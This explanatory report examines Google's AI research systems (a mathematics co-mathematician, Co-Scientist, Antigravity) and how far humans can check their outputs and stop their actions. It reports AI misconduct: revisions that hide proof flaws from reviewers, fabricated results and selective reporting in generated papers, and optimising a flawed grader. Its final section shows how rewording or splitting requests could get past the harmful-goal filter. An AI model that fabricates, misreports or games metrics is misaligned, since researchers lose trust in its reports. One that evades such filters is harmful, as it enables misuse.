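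The mathematician Marc Lackenby used it on a question about finite groups from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems. One can define a group by listing generators and the equations, called relations, that they satisfy. The question was whether every finite group has a finite description of this kind in which removing any one relation makes the group infinite. One workstream tried to prove this and another to disprove it. A reviewing agent found a gap in the first proof that came back, so a pass-or-fail check would have discarded it. Lackenby read it anyway, saw what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy", and realised that he could fill the gap. The system wrote out the full proof, which shows that the answer is yes, and he then generalised it.

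Zheng and colleagues describe other successes, but they selected these cases, and they acknowledge that some users found the system less helpful. Lackenby thinks it works best for people who already know the area. If he is right, it most benefits a small group of people, who are also the best able to spot its mistakes.

Epoch AI tested the system on the original version of FrontierMath's fourth and hardest tier, entering the problems itself so that Google's developers could not see them. The co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind most of its agents, had scored 19%. Zheng and colleagues credit the parallel workstreams, the reviews and the tools for the improvement. But Epoch AI normally caps how much text a model may generate, while this system had up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on computation. Some of the improvement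 may have come from the extra computation.

In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the original problem set with a corrected one of 43 problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set in September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI helped fund the benchmark (*Calabi-Yau at 50*, 2026). The two sets differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the earlier record of 48% is clearly no longer close to the best that a general model can do.

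### Whether experts can keep up

An obvious objection to relying on expert review is that there are too few experts. Zheng and colleagues point out that an AI system can write a 20-page proof in minutes, while a specialist may need days to verify it. For some research problems, only a handful of people can judge a solution, and peer review in mathematics usually takes more than a year. The organisers of First Proof did not grade the answers to their first ten questions. For a second set, they invited companies and academic teams to a graded test and accepted only four systems. Creating, testing and grading it took from March to June 2026, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026).

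Reviewing agents can take over some of the reading, but Zheng and colleagues observed that when an agent cannot repair a flawed argument, repeated revision sometimes hides the flaw from the reviewers. People also find such arguments hard to untangle. This was relatively rare, but a proof that has survived many rounds of automated review may contain an unusually well-hidden mistake. Professional typesetting makes mistakes even easier to miss, because mathematicians tend to associate it with careful work.

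The Checking premise requires people to test outputs before anyone relies on them. A backlog does not by itself violate this premise, because a proof does no harm while it sits unread. The premise fails if people start to use results because they look right and nobody has time to read them. In pure mathematics, this usually leads to a faulty paper and perhaps others that build on it. It could be more serious in cryptography, where experts have also used Deep Think, because other people's security may depend on the proof.

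### What formal proofs have settled

The usual reply is that machines can do the checking as well as the writing, if someone translates the proofs into Lean.

This has already worked for some research results. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a theorem about plasma, a gas of charged particles. Deep Think wrote the original proof, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean under a mathematician's supervision. Neither model had to be reliable, because Lean checked the result. The method does not always succeed, and AlphaProof failed with the four-dimensional Kakeya proof. Only a tiny part of the mathematical literature exists in Lean, so if a proof relies on recent papers, someone may have to formalise those first.

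Lean verified a proof of Erdős problem 728, but people who knew the literature still had to judge how original it was. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced the proof in Lean, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof was hard to follow, so a mathematician wrote a readable version with ChatGPT's help and checked it by hand. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), which contains that version, calls this the first Erdős problem that an AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature. Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for the result and is also a co-author of the Erdős study, says the argument closely follows earlier human work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the problem as minor and solvable by known methods.

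Lean might have saved the mathematicians in the Erdős study a substantial amount of reading. If it had eliminated all 137 flawed answers, they would still have had to read the 63 correct ones and the 12 that they could not classify. Four of those 75 were new, or about 5%, compared with 2% of the original 212. But 50 of the 75 answered the wrong question, and Lean would have accepted those too if the formal statement contained the same misreading.

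Even a careful translation of a problem may not capture the question the mathematician meant to ask. Problem 75 asks whether an infinite graph with certain properties exists, and Aletheia correctly answered the question on the website by applying a published theorem. The website had copied the question accurately from a paper by Erdős. Feng and colleagues discovered only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper, although he had stated it correctly in two others. A Lean proof of the website's version would have been valid but would not have answered his actual question.

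OpenAI provided a much larger test in October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. Mathematicians don't have to check the formalised results line by line, but they still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and search the literature for earlier solutions.

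## Checking in the laboratory: Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist, Google's Gemini-based system for proposing research hypotheses, deals mostly with questions that can only be answered by experiment. A mathematician can check a proof by reading it, but to find out whether a drug kills leukaemia cells, someone has to grow the cells, add the drug and measure how many survive. Even a good result doesn't show that the drug would help a patient. Co-Scientist can write far more hypotheses than a laboratory could test, so it matters a great deal how the system and its users choose among them.

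Google first described Co-Scientist in February 2025. Nature published the peer-reviewed account, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2026), on 19 May 2026, fourteen months after receiving it. The paper's evaluations date from early 2025 and involve models that Google and its rivals have since replaced. Gottweis and colleagues expect newer models to produce better hypotheses, because the surrounding software does not depend on a particular model.

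### How the agents work together

A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language and can add preferences and constraints, such as the experimental techniques the laboratory has available. A supervisor agent divides the goal into tasks and assigns them to six other kinds of agent. Each is Gemini with different instructions:

- The Generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among scientists.
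- The Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, which helps the system to avoid spending all its effort on variants of one idea.
- The Reflection agent reviews hypotheses for correctness, quality and novelty. In its most thorough kind of review, it splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and examines them separately.
- The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs.
- The Evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the hypotheses that rank highest.
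- The Meta-review agent looks for patterns in the reviews and comparisons, passes them to the other agents as feedback, and writes the final proposal.

The agents run repeatedly and in parallel, so a hypothesis may go through many rounds of criticism and rewriting. The scientist can suggest or reject an idea at any point. As in AlphaEvolve, Gemini itself does not change.

With more computation, Co-Scientist can generate, review and compare more hypotheses. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the system spends most of its computation on verifying hypotheses. Here, verification means comparing claims with published papers and with databases such as ChEMBL (drug-like compounds) and UniProt (proteins). In some collaborations, Google is also testing AlphaFold as a tool the agents can call. These comparisons can expose a hypothesis that contradicts known facts, but they are much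 less useful for catching a false one that fits everything in the literature.

Gottweis and colleagues changed or removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Web search mattered for the Reflection agent because it stopped the system from proposing hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible. Rewriting by the Evolution agent also considerably improved the hypotheses.

### The tournament

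The Ranking agent uses Gemini to judge which of two hypotheses is better. It compares leading hypotheses through a simulated debate of several turns and gives the others a shorter comparison. The debates improved the rankings and reduced positional bias, a tendency to favour a hypothesis because of where it appears in the prompt.

A hundred hypotheses form 4,950 different pairs, so comparing them all would be wasteful. The Ranking agent concentrates on pairs of similar hypotheses and on hypotheses that are new or already near the top. Google borrowed the Elo rating from chess to rank hypotheses that may never have been compared directly.

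Each hypothesis starts with 1,200 points, and its rating goes up or down after each comparison. If one hypothesis leads another by d points, the formula for its expected share of wins is

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>).

Suppose hypothesis A has 1,400 points and hypothesis B has 1,200. A leads by 200 points, and 10<sup>−200/400</sup> is about 0.316, so A should win 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 76%, of their comparisons. The expected share is 50% with equal ratings and about 91% with a lead of 400 points.

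After each comparison, K × (1 − E) points move from the loser to the winner, where K is a constant that controls how fast ratings change. With a K of 32, which is common in chess, A would gain about 8 points for beating B but lose about 24 if B won. An unexpected result therefore changes the ratings more than an expected one. After many comparisons, the ratings settle near values that predict how often each hypothesis wins.

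### Why a high rating can go to a false hypothesis

Fixed rules determine who wins a chess game, so Elo ratings in chess don't depend on anyone's opinion. Google DeepMind compares the tournament to AlphaGo, but fixed rules also determined who won AlphaGo's games. In a debate between two hypotheses about liver disease, Gemini generates the arguments for both sides and then chooses the winner, with no such rule to settle the result.

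Turning the formula round makes the consequence clear. If Gemini prefers one hypothesis to another in a share p of comparisons, the gap between their ratings tends towards

d = 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(p / (1 − p)).

The right-hand side contains only Gemini's preference. Suppose A is true and B is false, but more papers discuss the mechanism behind B, and Gemini prefers B 76% of the time. B will end up about 200 points ahead. Extra comparisons will measure this preference more precisely without correcting it. The models that checked NVIDIA's Olympiad proofs had a similar blind spot.

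Ratings are also relative to the other hypotheses in the tournament. If all the hypotheses are poor, one still finishes first, and its score doesn't indicate that the scientist should ignore the whole list.

The ratings may well still be a good guide to which ideas are worth testing, because Gemini was trained on a great deal of biology. Comparing the ratings with evidence from outside the tournament would show how good a guide they are.

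### Testing the ratings

In early 2025, the developers tested Co-Scientist's ratings on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Co-Scientist produced and rated several answers to each question. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right for 78.4% of the questions. But specialists already knew the answers to these questions, whereas a useful hypothesis goes beyond what anyone has established. It is unclear whether Gemini would judge such hypotheses equally well.

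A larger analysis covered 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine. Gottweis and colleagues divided each run into ten equal periods and compared the ratings of the hypotheses from each. Both the best rating and the average of the top ten rose over time, with no sign of a plateau. They take this as evidence that more computation gives better hypotheses. That may be true, but the agents write later hypotheses after receiving feedback about which earlier ones won, so the ratings would also rise if the agents were only getting better at satisfying the judge.

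Seven biomedical experts also wrote 15 difficult research goals and gave their best guesses at the solutions. Co-Scientist eventually rated its own hypotheses well above the general models' answers, although OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1 were competitive with much less computation. It could also start from an expert's guess and produce a higher-rated version. Gottweis and colleagues call this result preliminary, and it again depends on Co-Scientist's own ratings.

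The experts' opinions are more informative. For 11 of the goals, they ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, and the highest scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09), but the ranking is too close to chance to show that the experts preferred it. Random ranking would give each model an average of 2.5. Co-Scientist's 11 ranks add up to 26, compared with 27.5 expected by chance, and that total would typically vary by three or four by chance alone.

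Four language models judged the answers for all 15 goals, and each preferred Co-Scientist. Two of the models came from OpenAI, so Gemini's preference for its own style cannot fully explain the result. Still, companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models may favor the same features in an answer. The experts, by contrast, barely had a preference, which is a reason for caution. Gottweis and colleagues say that these evaluations are too small for reliable conclusions.

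### Drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia

Acute myeloid leukaemia is an aggressive blood cancer that often returns after treatment. The researchers used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat it. Repurposing an approved drug is attractive because doctors already know a lot about its safety and manufacturers already produce it.

Co-Scientist started from 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which make 78,200 possible pairs. For this leukaemia, the researchers showed the 30 top-ranked candidates to oncologists, who picked five, preferring drugs that act on several processes involved in relapse and resistance, such as inflammation and abnormal cell growth. The laboratory then tested the five in dishes on four lines of leukaemia cells, which represent different subtypes of the disease, and on one line of non-leukaemic blood cells, TK6, as a control.

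Three of the five drugs, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, reduced the survival of leukaemia cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not. Binimetinib had the most striking result. A drug's IC50 is the concentration that produces half of its maximum effect, so a lower value means a more potent drug. Binimetinib's IC50 was as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the leukaemia lines and much higher in the control cells.

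But doctors had already tried binimetinib, Co-Scientist's most potent candidate in the dish, against this disease. In a phase II trial, a mid-sized test of whether a treatment works, the drug on its own had limited effect in people who had been through many other treatments and whose cancer had mutations in the RAS genes.

Co-Scientist proposed giving binimetinib at the start of treatment instead, when the cancer might respond differently. In a later analysis, which also considered side effects and patients' characteristics, it identified frail, heavily pretreated patients as a suitable group. Many such patients take antifungal medicines that interfere with how the body breaks down other cancer drugs, and binimetinib mostly avoids this problem. This is a sensible safety point, but it does not explain why the drug would work better in a group resembling the one in the failed trial. Gottweis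 and colleagues present the analysis as a success without discussing the tension between the two proposals.

In a second round, the researchers sought more novel candidates by asking for ones with no earlier laboratory evidence of activity against this leukaemia. They also withheld the extra information Co-Scientist had received before, including expert feedback and DepMap scores, which measure how much cancer cells depend on particular genes. Experts chose three compounds from the list: nanvuranlat, KIRA6 and leflunomide. KIRA6 did well, but the other two had limited effect on the leukaemia cells the laboratory tested.

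KIRA6 blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with stress. Co-Scientist's own review noted that researchers had already studied this protein in the disease, though not with KIRA6, and rated the idea as moderately novel. KIRA6 is also an experimental compound and not an approved medicine, so the usual safety advantage of repurposing does not apply. Its results varied widely between cell lines:

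| Cells | IC50 of KIRA6 (nanomolar) | Compared with the control cells |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 | 18 times as sensitive |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 | Slightly more sensitive |
| TK6 (control) | 180 | |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 | About 5 times less sensitive |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 | About 10 times less sensitive |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the control, which could allow a dose that harms cancer cells and spares healthy ones. They suggest the compound may suit subtypes with primitive, stem-like cells. For HL-60 and MOLM-13, however, an effective dose would do more damage to the control cells. Only one of the four leukaemia lines gives a clearly encouraging result, and a single control line cannot represent all healthy tissues.

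In the third set of experiments, Co-Scientist proposed combinations of drugs. Laboratories cannot test every combination, since 2,300 drugs form about 2.6 million pairs and 2 billion groups of three. The aim is synergy, where drugs do more together than expected from their separate effects. If one drug kills 30% of cells, another kills 40%, and they act independently, 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cells should survive both. The pair is synergistic if it kills more than the other 58%.

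The researchers tested seven combinations on two leukaemia cell lines. In MOLM-13 cells, the drugs mostly worked in synergy. In KG-1a cells, which have a mutation linked to chemotherapy resistance, the results were mixed, and some drugs weakened one another. A doctor would therefore need to know which kind of cancer a patient has before using such a combination, and Gottweis and colleagues say that telling these patients apart will take further work.

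All of these experiments compared leukaemia cells with control cells. The paper describes no comparison with drugs chosen in another way, for example by oncologists working without Co-Scientist or at random from compounds known to kill cancer cells. So we can't tell how much Co-Scientist improved the success rate. Many cancer drugs kill leukaemia cells in a dish, so three successes out of five is less impressive than it sounds. With only five drugs, the result is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%.

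*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) discusses how strongly researchers should word claims about AI. It accepts that Co-Scientist, under expert guidance, generated candidates that cell experiments supported, but warns against mistaking this for a broader discovery. Gottweis and colleagues are similarly careful in places, describing the cell tests as a viability check and saying that good results in a dish do not guarantee success in a living body.

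### Liver fibrosis

Liver fibrosis is a build-up of scar tissue that can eventually lead to organ failure. Gary Peltz's group at Stanford University asked Co-Scientist for epigenetic changes that might contribute to it. Epigenetic changes affect which genes a cell uses without altering the DNA sequence. Proteins that make or remove such changes are possible drug targets.

Experts selected three of the top-ranked targets, and Co-Scientist identified drugs that act on them. The laboratory tested the drugs on human hepatic organoids, small clusters of liver tissue grown from human cells, and monitored the organoids with live imaging. Drugs for two of the three targets reduced fibrosis significantly without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs was vorinostat, which the US Food and Drug Administration had already approved for a type of cancer.

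An organoid contains several kinds of cell and models a liver more closely than a single cell line in a dish does. But it lacks a blood supply and a complete immune system, which both affect how scarring develops in a patient.

This case included a small comparison with human judgement. Peltz told New Scientist in March 2025 that he had also chosen two drugs himself, with more published evidence behind them, and that neither worked. Two of Co-Scientist's three drugs did, which is suggestive, but if the two effective drugs had fallen at random among the five, both would have been among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. Showing that Co-Scientist chooses drugs better than experts do would require testing many more drugs and including several more experts.

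### How genetic elements spread between bacteria

In the third case, the experiments were already finished. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They had discovered how one family of these elements reaches so many species, but had not yet published the answer. They asked Co-Scientist the question to see whether it would reach the same explanation.

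The elements, called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), depend on phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and delivers the DNA into it. Each tail fits only certain bacteria, so most phages infect only a narrow range of hosts. Cf-PICIs carry the instructions for their own shell but not for a tail, so they have to use tails from phages. Researchers had found them in quite different species, including *E. coli* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, even though their need for phage tails would be expected to give them a narrow range too.

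Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of many different phages. Because the tail determines which bacteria a shell can enter, borrowing different tails gives cf-PICIs access to different hosts. The hypothesis matched the main finding of the unpublished work, and Co-Scientist took two days to produce it.

One strength of the test is that the result was unpublished, so Gemini could not simply have memorised it, and the researchers could compare the hypothesis with completed experiments. Penadés told the BBC in February 2025 that Co-Scientist had returned five hypotheses, all of which made sense, and that his group was already working on one that they had never considered. Such a list is far more useful when the correct hypothesis is ranked first.

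However, this is one question, and the people who chose it knew that it had a good answer. Much of the difficulty in research is finding such questions. The two days also cover only generating the hypotheses. Without the laboratory work, nobody would have known that the first one on the list was correct.

### The dispute over novelty

Gottweis and colleagues call the fibrosis targets novel and the bacterial hypothesis groundbreaking. Michael Le Page questioned both descriptions in New Scientist in March 2025.

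Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs Co-Scientist identified were all well known to act against fibrosis, and that he saw nothing new in the result. Peltz's answer was that Co-Scientist had picked better drugs from the available evidence than he had, which could be true even if others had already thought of them. If so, the system is useful for choosing among known possibilities. That is valuable in drug research, but it is a weaker claim than the discovery of new targets.

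On the bacterial question, Le Page pointed out that Penadés's group had published a paper in 2023 about how cf-PICIs take tails from phages, and had given it to Co-Scientist. At that time, the group thought the elements could take tails only from phages in the same bacterial cell. The group later discovered that they can also pick up loose tails outside the cell, which gives them access to tails from many more phages. The 2023 paper gave Co-Scientist the central idea, which it then had to extend.

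Penadés accepted that all the pieces had already been published, but he saw putting them together as the achievement. Le Page also suggested a less flattering explanation, that Co-Scientist may have overlooked the supposed limitation that had held the researchers back. Both explanations could be true. Someone who does not share a field's assumptions may reach the right answer because of it, but will sometimes also propose an idea that the field had good reason to reject.

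The paper's statement that Co-Scientist received only minimal background information is compatible with this account, since a short prompt can include the most important reference. But a reader who saw only that statement would probably overestimate how much the system had to work out itself. The case is good evidence that Co-Scientist can combine published findings into a correct hypothesis, but it gives little indication of what the system could do if an essential finding were missing.

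Human scientists also build most of their hypotheses from published findings, so this objection does not make the system's work worthless. It mainly suggests that Co-Scientist should help most where the relevant findings are scattered across papers that few people have read together, and least where nobody has yet made the key observation.

An experiment cannot settle a dispute over whether a hypothesis is new. Vorinostat would have the same effect on an organoid whether or not Co-Scientist was the first to suggest it. Someone has to search the literature, as the mathematicians did for Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems. Co-Scientist's novelty reviews are only a partial substitute, because it relies on open-access papers and may miss earlier work behind a paywall. It also has access to few negative results, which researchers often leave unpublished, so another laboratory may have already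 tried and abandoned a hypothesis that looks new.

### From many hypotheses to a few experiments

In each case, people or circumstances had narrowed the list before there was a laboratory result to compare it with:

| Case | Hypotheses available | Selection | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, existing drugs | 30 shown to experts, from a longer ranking | Oncologists chose five | 5 | 3 worked, 2 did not |
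| Leukaemia, no earlier laboratory evidence | A ranked list of unstated length | Experts chose three | 3 | 1 worked in some cell lines, 2 had limited effect |
| Leukaemia, combinations | Total not stated | Not described in the main article | 7 | Mostly synergy in one cell line, mixed in the other |
| Liver fibrosis | Total not stated | Experts chose three targets | Drugs for 3 targets | 2 worked, 1 did not |
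| Spread of bacterial elements | Five, according to Penadés | Researchers chose a question they had already answered | 1, in earlier experiments | It matched |

Four of the eight single drugs tested for leukaemia did not have the intended effect, although Gemini had ranked them highly and specialists had picked them from the list. The main benefit of laboratory checking is that it catches errors like these, which both models and people had missed in review. A compound's effect on cells does not depend on how persuasive the argument for it was, so an experiment does not share the blind spots of the model that proposed the compound.

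However, the laboratory tested only five of the 30 drugs that the oncologists saw, and some of the other 25 may have been better. The success rate of the five also reflects the oncologists' judgement, so it does not measure Co-Scientist's ranking alone. To separate the two, a laboratory could test a random sample from the list alongside the experts' choices. It could also test some low-ranked candidates to see whether the ratings help predict the results.

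Nobody is known to have independently replicated the three cases. Later users have reported further successes, but mostly in cooperation with Google, which says it developed the system with researchers from more than 100 institutions. Google DeepMind describes how Filippo Menolascina used Co-Scientist to find new drug combinations for liver disease and to study why the approved drug resmetirom helps only some patients. But Google thanks him as a collaborator in its announcement of the system, so his work is not an outside test of Google's claims.

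Nature published a paper on Robin, a system from another developer, on the same day as the Co-Scientist paper. Robin uses several AI agents to propose treatments and follow-up experiments. Nature Asia reports that it identified possible new drug targets, which would also need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Both teams say that their systems are meant to work with researchers and that a scientist would always be involved. Robin's results make it more plausible that language models can suggest useful experiments, but they do not confirm any of the findings about leukaemia, fibrosis or bacteria.

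For medicines, the Checking premise holds fairly well despite these gaps. Regulators require clinical trials before companies can sell a drug for a new use, whether a person or a program suggested it. A bad hypothesis from Co-Scientist is therefore much more likely to waste a laboratory's time than to harm a patient. This protection comes from institutions that long predate Co-Scientist, and it is weaker outside medicine. No regulator requires a hypothesis about how bacteria exchange genes to be tested before researchers build on it, so the check depends on whether somebody considers the experiment worth doing.

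Testing a hypothesis also takes far longer than writing one. Co-Scientist took two days on the bacterial question, while experiments on cells or organoids can take weeks or months and clinical trials usually take years. Better models will widen this gap unless laboratories become faster too. Gottweis and colleagues hope eventually to connect Co-Scientist to automated laboratories, so that it could propose an experiment, receive the result and revise its hypothesis without waiting for a person. That would let laboratories test many more candidates, but it could also remove the step where experts decide which experiments go ahead.

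## Abilities and actions beyond the task

The version of Co-Scientist described in Nature in May 2026 produced only written proposals. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which compares systems that automate research, notes that human collaborators then did the laboratory tests. In August 2026, Google published an extended version that also plans experiments, sends instructions to equipment and writes papers. This casts doubt on Limited action, the premise that a science system changes nothing in the world by itself. Limited ability was already in doubt, because every version of Co-Scientist is built on Gemini.

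Other developers had connected language models to equipment earlier. In 2023, Coscientist, which is unrelated to Google's similarly named AI co-scientist, planned and carried out chemistry experiments under human oversight.

### Co-Scientist with laboratory equipment

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) reports tests of the extended system in materials science, biology and computer science. The system had a different degree of autonomy in each field. According to TechFeed, which summarises an article in The Decoder, people led the materials work, shared the biology work with the system, and provided only the initial set-up in computer science.

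The first materials project concerned MXenes, sheets a few atoms thick that contain a metal and usually carbon. Chemists normally make them by etching a solid with hazardous chemicals. Co-Scientist designed a safer method for making them in a semi-automated chemical vapour deposition reactor, a furnace in which vapours react and leave a thin solid layer on a surface. After 25 rounds of human feedback, the reactor produced a layered material that resembles the intended MXene, but its atomic structure is still unconfirmed.

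In the second project, Deep Think adapted recipes for three semiconductors to the laboratory's equipment. Writing a recipe took minutes instead of days. TechFeed reports that Deep Think controlled the equipment directly. Someone still had to load the samples by hand. All three semiconductors grew on the first attempt as films one layer thick, but the crystals were smaller and less uniform than those from optimised recipes. Schmidgall does not know whether Deep Think's recipes would work in another laboratory.

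In the biology test, Co-Scientist predicted how colonies of engineered *E. coli* spread. Their patterns depend on the concentration of IPTG, a chemical that switches on the added genes. The system wrote its own image-analysis software, studied a small set of images, and predicted the patterns at other concentrations, but it took no new physical action. Schmidgall says the predictions quantitatively matched unpublished laboratory measurements. TechFeed reports more specifically that they matched on three of four features of the colonies' shape. The system was also predicting results for conditions between those it had already seen, which is easier than predicting how a different organism would behave.

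In computer science, Co-Scientist designed Agent_H, a system for answering medical questions. It sorts each question by type, generates many answers in parallel and refines them. On two versions of HealthBench, a test made up of medical conversations, Agent_H scored higher than six frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5. Three doctors then compared its answers with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro without knowing which was which. Agent_H had a statistically significant advantage in only one of nine categories, a lower risk of harm.

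Even that advantage could be due to chance. If Agent_H were no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro in any category, and the nine comparisons were independent with the usual 5% chance of a false positive each, the probability of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95<sup>9</sup>, or about 37%. A correction for multiple comparisons would reduce this problem. The scores from the automatic grader, a smaller Gemini model, also agreed poorly with the doctors' opinions. Co-Scientist had worked with little supervision to improve a score that was a weak guide to what doctors value, much as AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited a flawed evaluator.

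### Papers written without a human author

The extended system also writes papers about its own computer experiments. Language models often invent results when they do this, so the developers added two safeguards. One penalises fabrication and plagiarism in the scores that guide the system. The other compares the numbers in a draft with the code's recorded output and removes claims that do not match.

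Thirty experts reviewed 150 generated papers without knowing which system had written them. With 450 reviews in total, each paper had three on average. TechFeed gives these results:

| Problem | Co-Scientist with safeguards | Co-Scientist without them | Another system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated main result | 4% | 46% | 90% |
| Entirely fabricated data | 0% | – | 44% |
| Content close to plagiarism | 16% | – | 60% |

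The safeguards helped. If each of the three groups contained 50 papers, 4% would be two papers, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. A journal that received hundreds of such papers would still have to check them for fabrications.

Schmidgall says two other problems remain. The description of the method sometimes differs from what the code did, and the system tends to report favourable data and leave out the rest. Comparing numbers with the record cannot catch selective reporting, because every number reported may be accurate. A reader would need the complete record of experiments to notice what was missing.

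### Antigravity and the search for new antibiotics

Antigravity is a Google platform on which AI agents write software and use other programs. In October 2026, Tian, Bileschi and colleagues presented it in *Google Antigravity* as a workbench for finding antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that kill bacteria. Bacteria do not easily become resistant to these peptides, so the peptides could replace some antibiotics that no longer work well.

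According to IT之家's *对抗超级细菌新武器*, a biologist sets the goal and research strategy, while the agent searches databases, analyses structures and summarises the literature. The agent uses ProtNLM, a specialised Google model that predicts a protein's function from its sequence, to scan millions of proteins of unknown function. It can also fetch structures from the AlphaFold database and highlight important regions in a 3D viewer shared with the biologist.

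Biologists could already do all this with separate programs, but Antigravity cuts the time from days to a single session. The search has produced one new candidate peptide, which the software predicts will act against bacteria that cause respiratory infections. Laboratory tests are under way to find out whether the peptide works.

This is close to the earlier example of AlphaFold connected to an agent that orders DNA, except that the agent orders nothing.

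Google has since used the same approach for drugs. *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity* (Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow that searches for compounds and proposes new macrocycles, molecules built around a large ring, that are more rigid than usual. A rigid molecule can bind more tightly if it already has the right shape, but chemists have to make the compound to find out whether it does.

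### Laboratories run by agents and robots

Google's researchers have also begun to connect agents to robots that handle experiments. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* (October 2026) describes closed-loop molecular design, in which the results of one experiment guide the agent's choice of the next. The goal is to find molecules that bind to proteins involved in cancer. Google Research reports single-digit nanomolar binders, which attach to their targets even at very low concentrations.

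In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced a larger project, an automated materials laboratory that it planned to open in Britain during 2026. The company said it would build the laboratory around Gemini, and that robots would make and measure hundreds of materials a day while researchers oversaw the work. At 300 materials a day, a person working an eight-hour shift would have 96 seconds to approve each one, so researchers would probably approve batches, or set general rules and look only at exceptions.

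### The last point at which a person can stop the system

Someone can usually interrupt a running program or switch off a furnace, but this helps only if they notice a problem in time. A planned decision is more dependable because the work cannot continue until someone makes it. The table gives the last such decision for each system, inferred from who does each step.

| System | What the system does | Last planned human decision |
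|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, materials | Writes recipes and sends instructions to the equipment | Loading the sample |
| Co-Scientist, biology | Predicts patterns from images | Whether to rely on the prediction |
| Co-Scientist, computer science | Designs, runs and tests software | The initial set-up |
| Antigravity, antimicrobial peptides | Searches databases and analyses structures | Whether to make and test the peptide |
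| Antigravity, drug-like compounds | Searches for compounds and proposes new ones | Whether to make the compound |
| Closed loop with robots | Chooses experiments using earlier results | Starting the loop, unless the operator adds a pause |

Both Antigravity workflows satisfy Limited action unless their users give the agents further permissions. Nothing physical happens until a laboratory decides to make the molecule. The biology test satisfies the premise for the same reason.

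The materials work meets this condition only partly. A person must load the sample into the furnace and can refuse to do so. But loading a sample doesn't require anyone to understand the recipe, and a technician who has seen fifty harmless recipes may not read the next one carefully. A mistake could damage equipment or release a toxic gas, although the harm would normally be limited to the laboratory.

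In computer science, the last planned decision came before Co-Scientist designed anything. The work consisted of running code, so the risk depended mostly on whether that code was isolated, as with AlphaEvolve.

Operators can replace some individual approvals with fixed limits. A furnace controller could reject any recipe that exceeds a certain temperature or combines two particular gases, whichever model wrote it. Google's data centres use the same arrangement, with Borg excluding unsuitable machines before AlphaEvolve's rule ranks the rest. Fixed limits work well when engineers can list the dangerous actions in advance. They mostly can for a furnace, but a new biological molecule made by a robot may be dangerous because of a property that nobody has measured.

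### Screening dangerous research goals

A laboratory can supervise Co-Scientist closely and still use it for a harmful project, so Google also has the system check each research goal before work begins and reject any that appear dangerous. The Reflection agent later reviews the hypotheses for safety as well as quality, according to Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*. This second check is needed because an innocent goal can lead to a dangerous hypothesis.

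In the February 2025 preprint introducing Co-Scientist, Google reported that the system passed an adversarial test of 1,200 harmful research goals on 40 topics, written with help from language models. Google called the analysis preliminary and did not publish the goals because they could be hazardous. That is a good reason to withhold them, but outsiders cannot easily assess the result without them. Goals written with a language model's help may also be more obviously harmful than those of a biologist who knows how to describe a dangerous project in neutral terms.

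TechFeed reports that the August 2026 version refused 98.7% of harmful research directions. The second test may have been harder, so this result does not mean that the screening got worse.

A refusal rate of 98.7% stops most careless misuse but may not stop someone who keeps trying. If each rewording of a request had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 50 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.987<sup>50</sup>, or about 48%. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that detects the subject will probably reject most rewordings too. Google can also suspend an account that makes many such requests. But someone who has learned how the filter responds can choose better wordings, or divide a project into questions that each look harmless.

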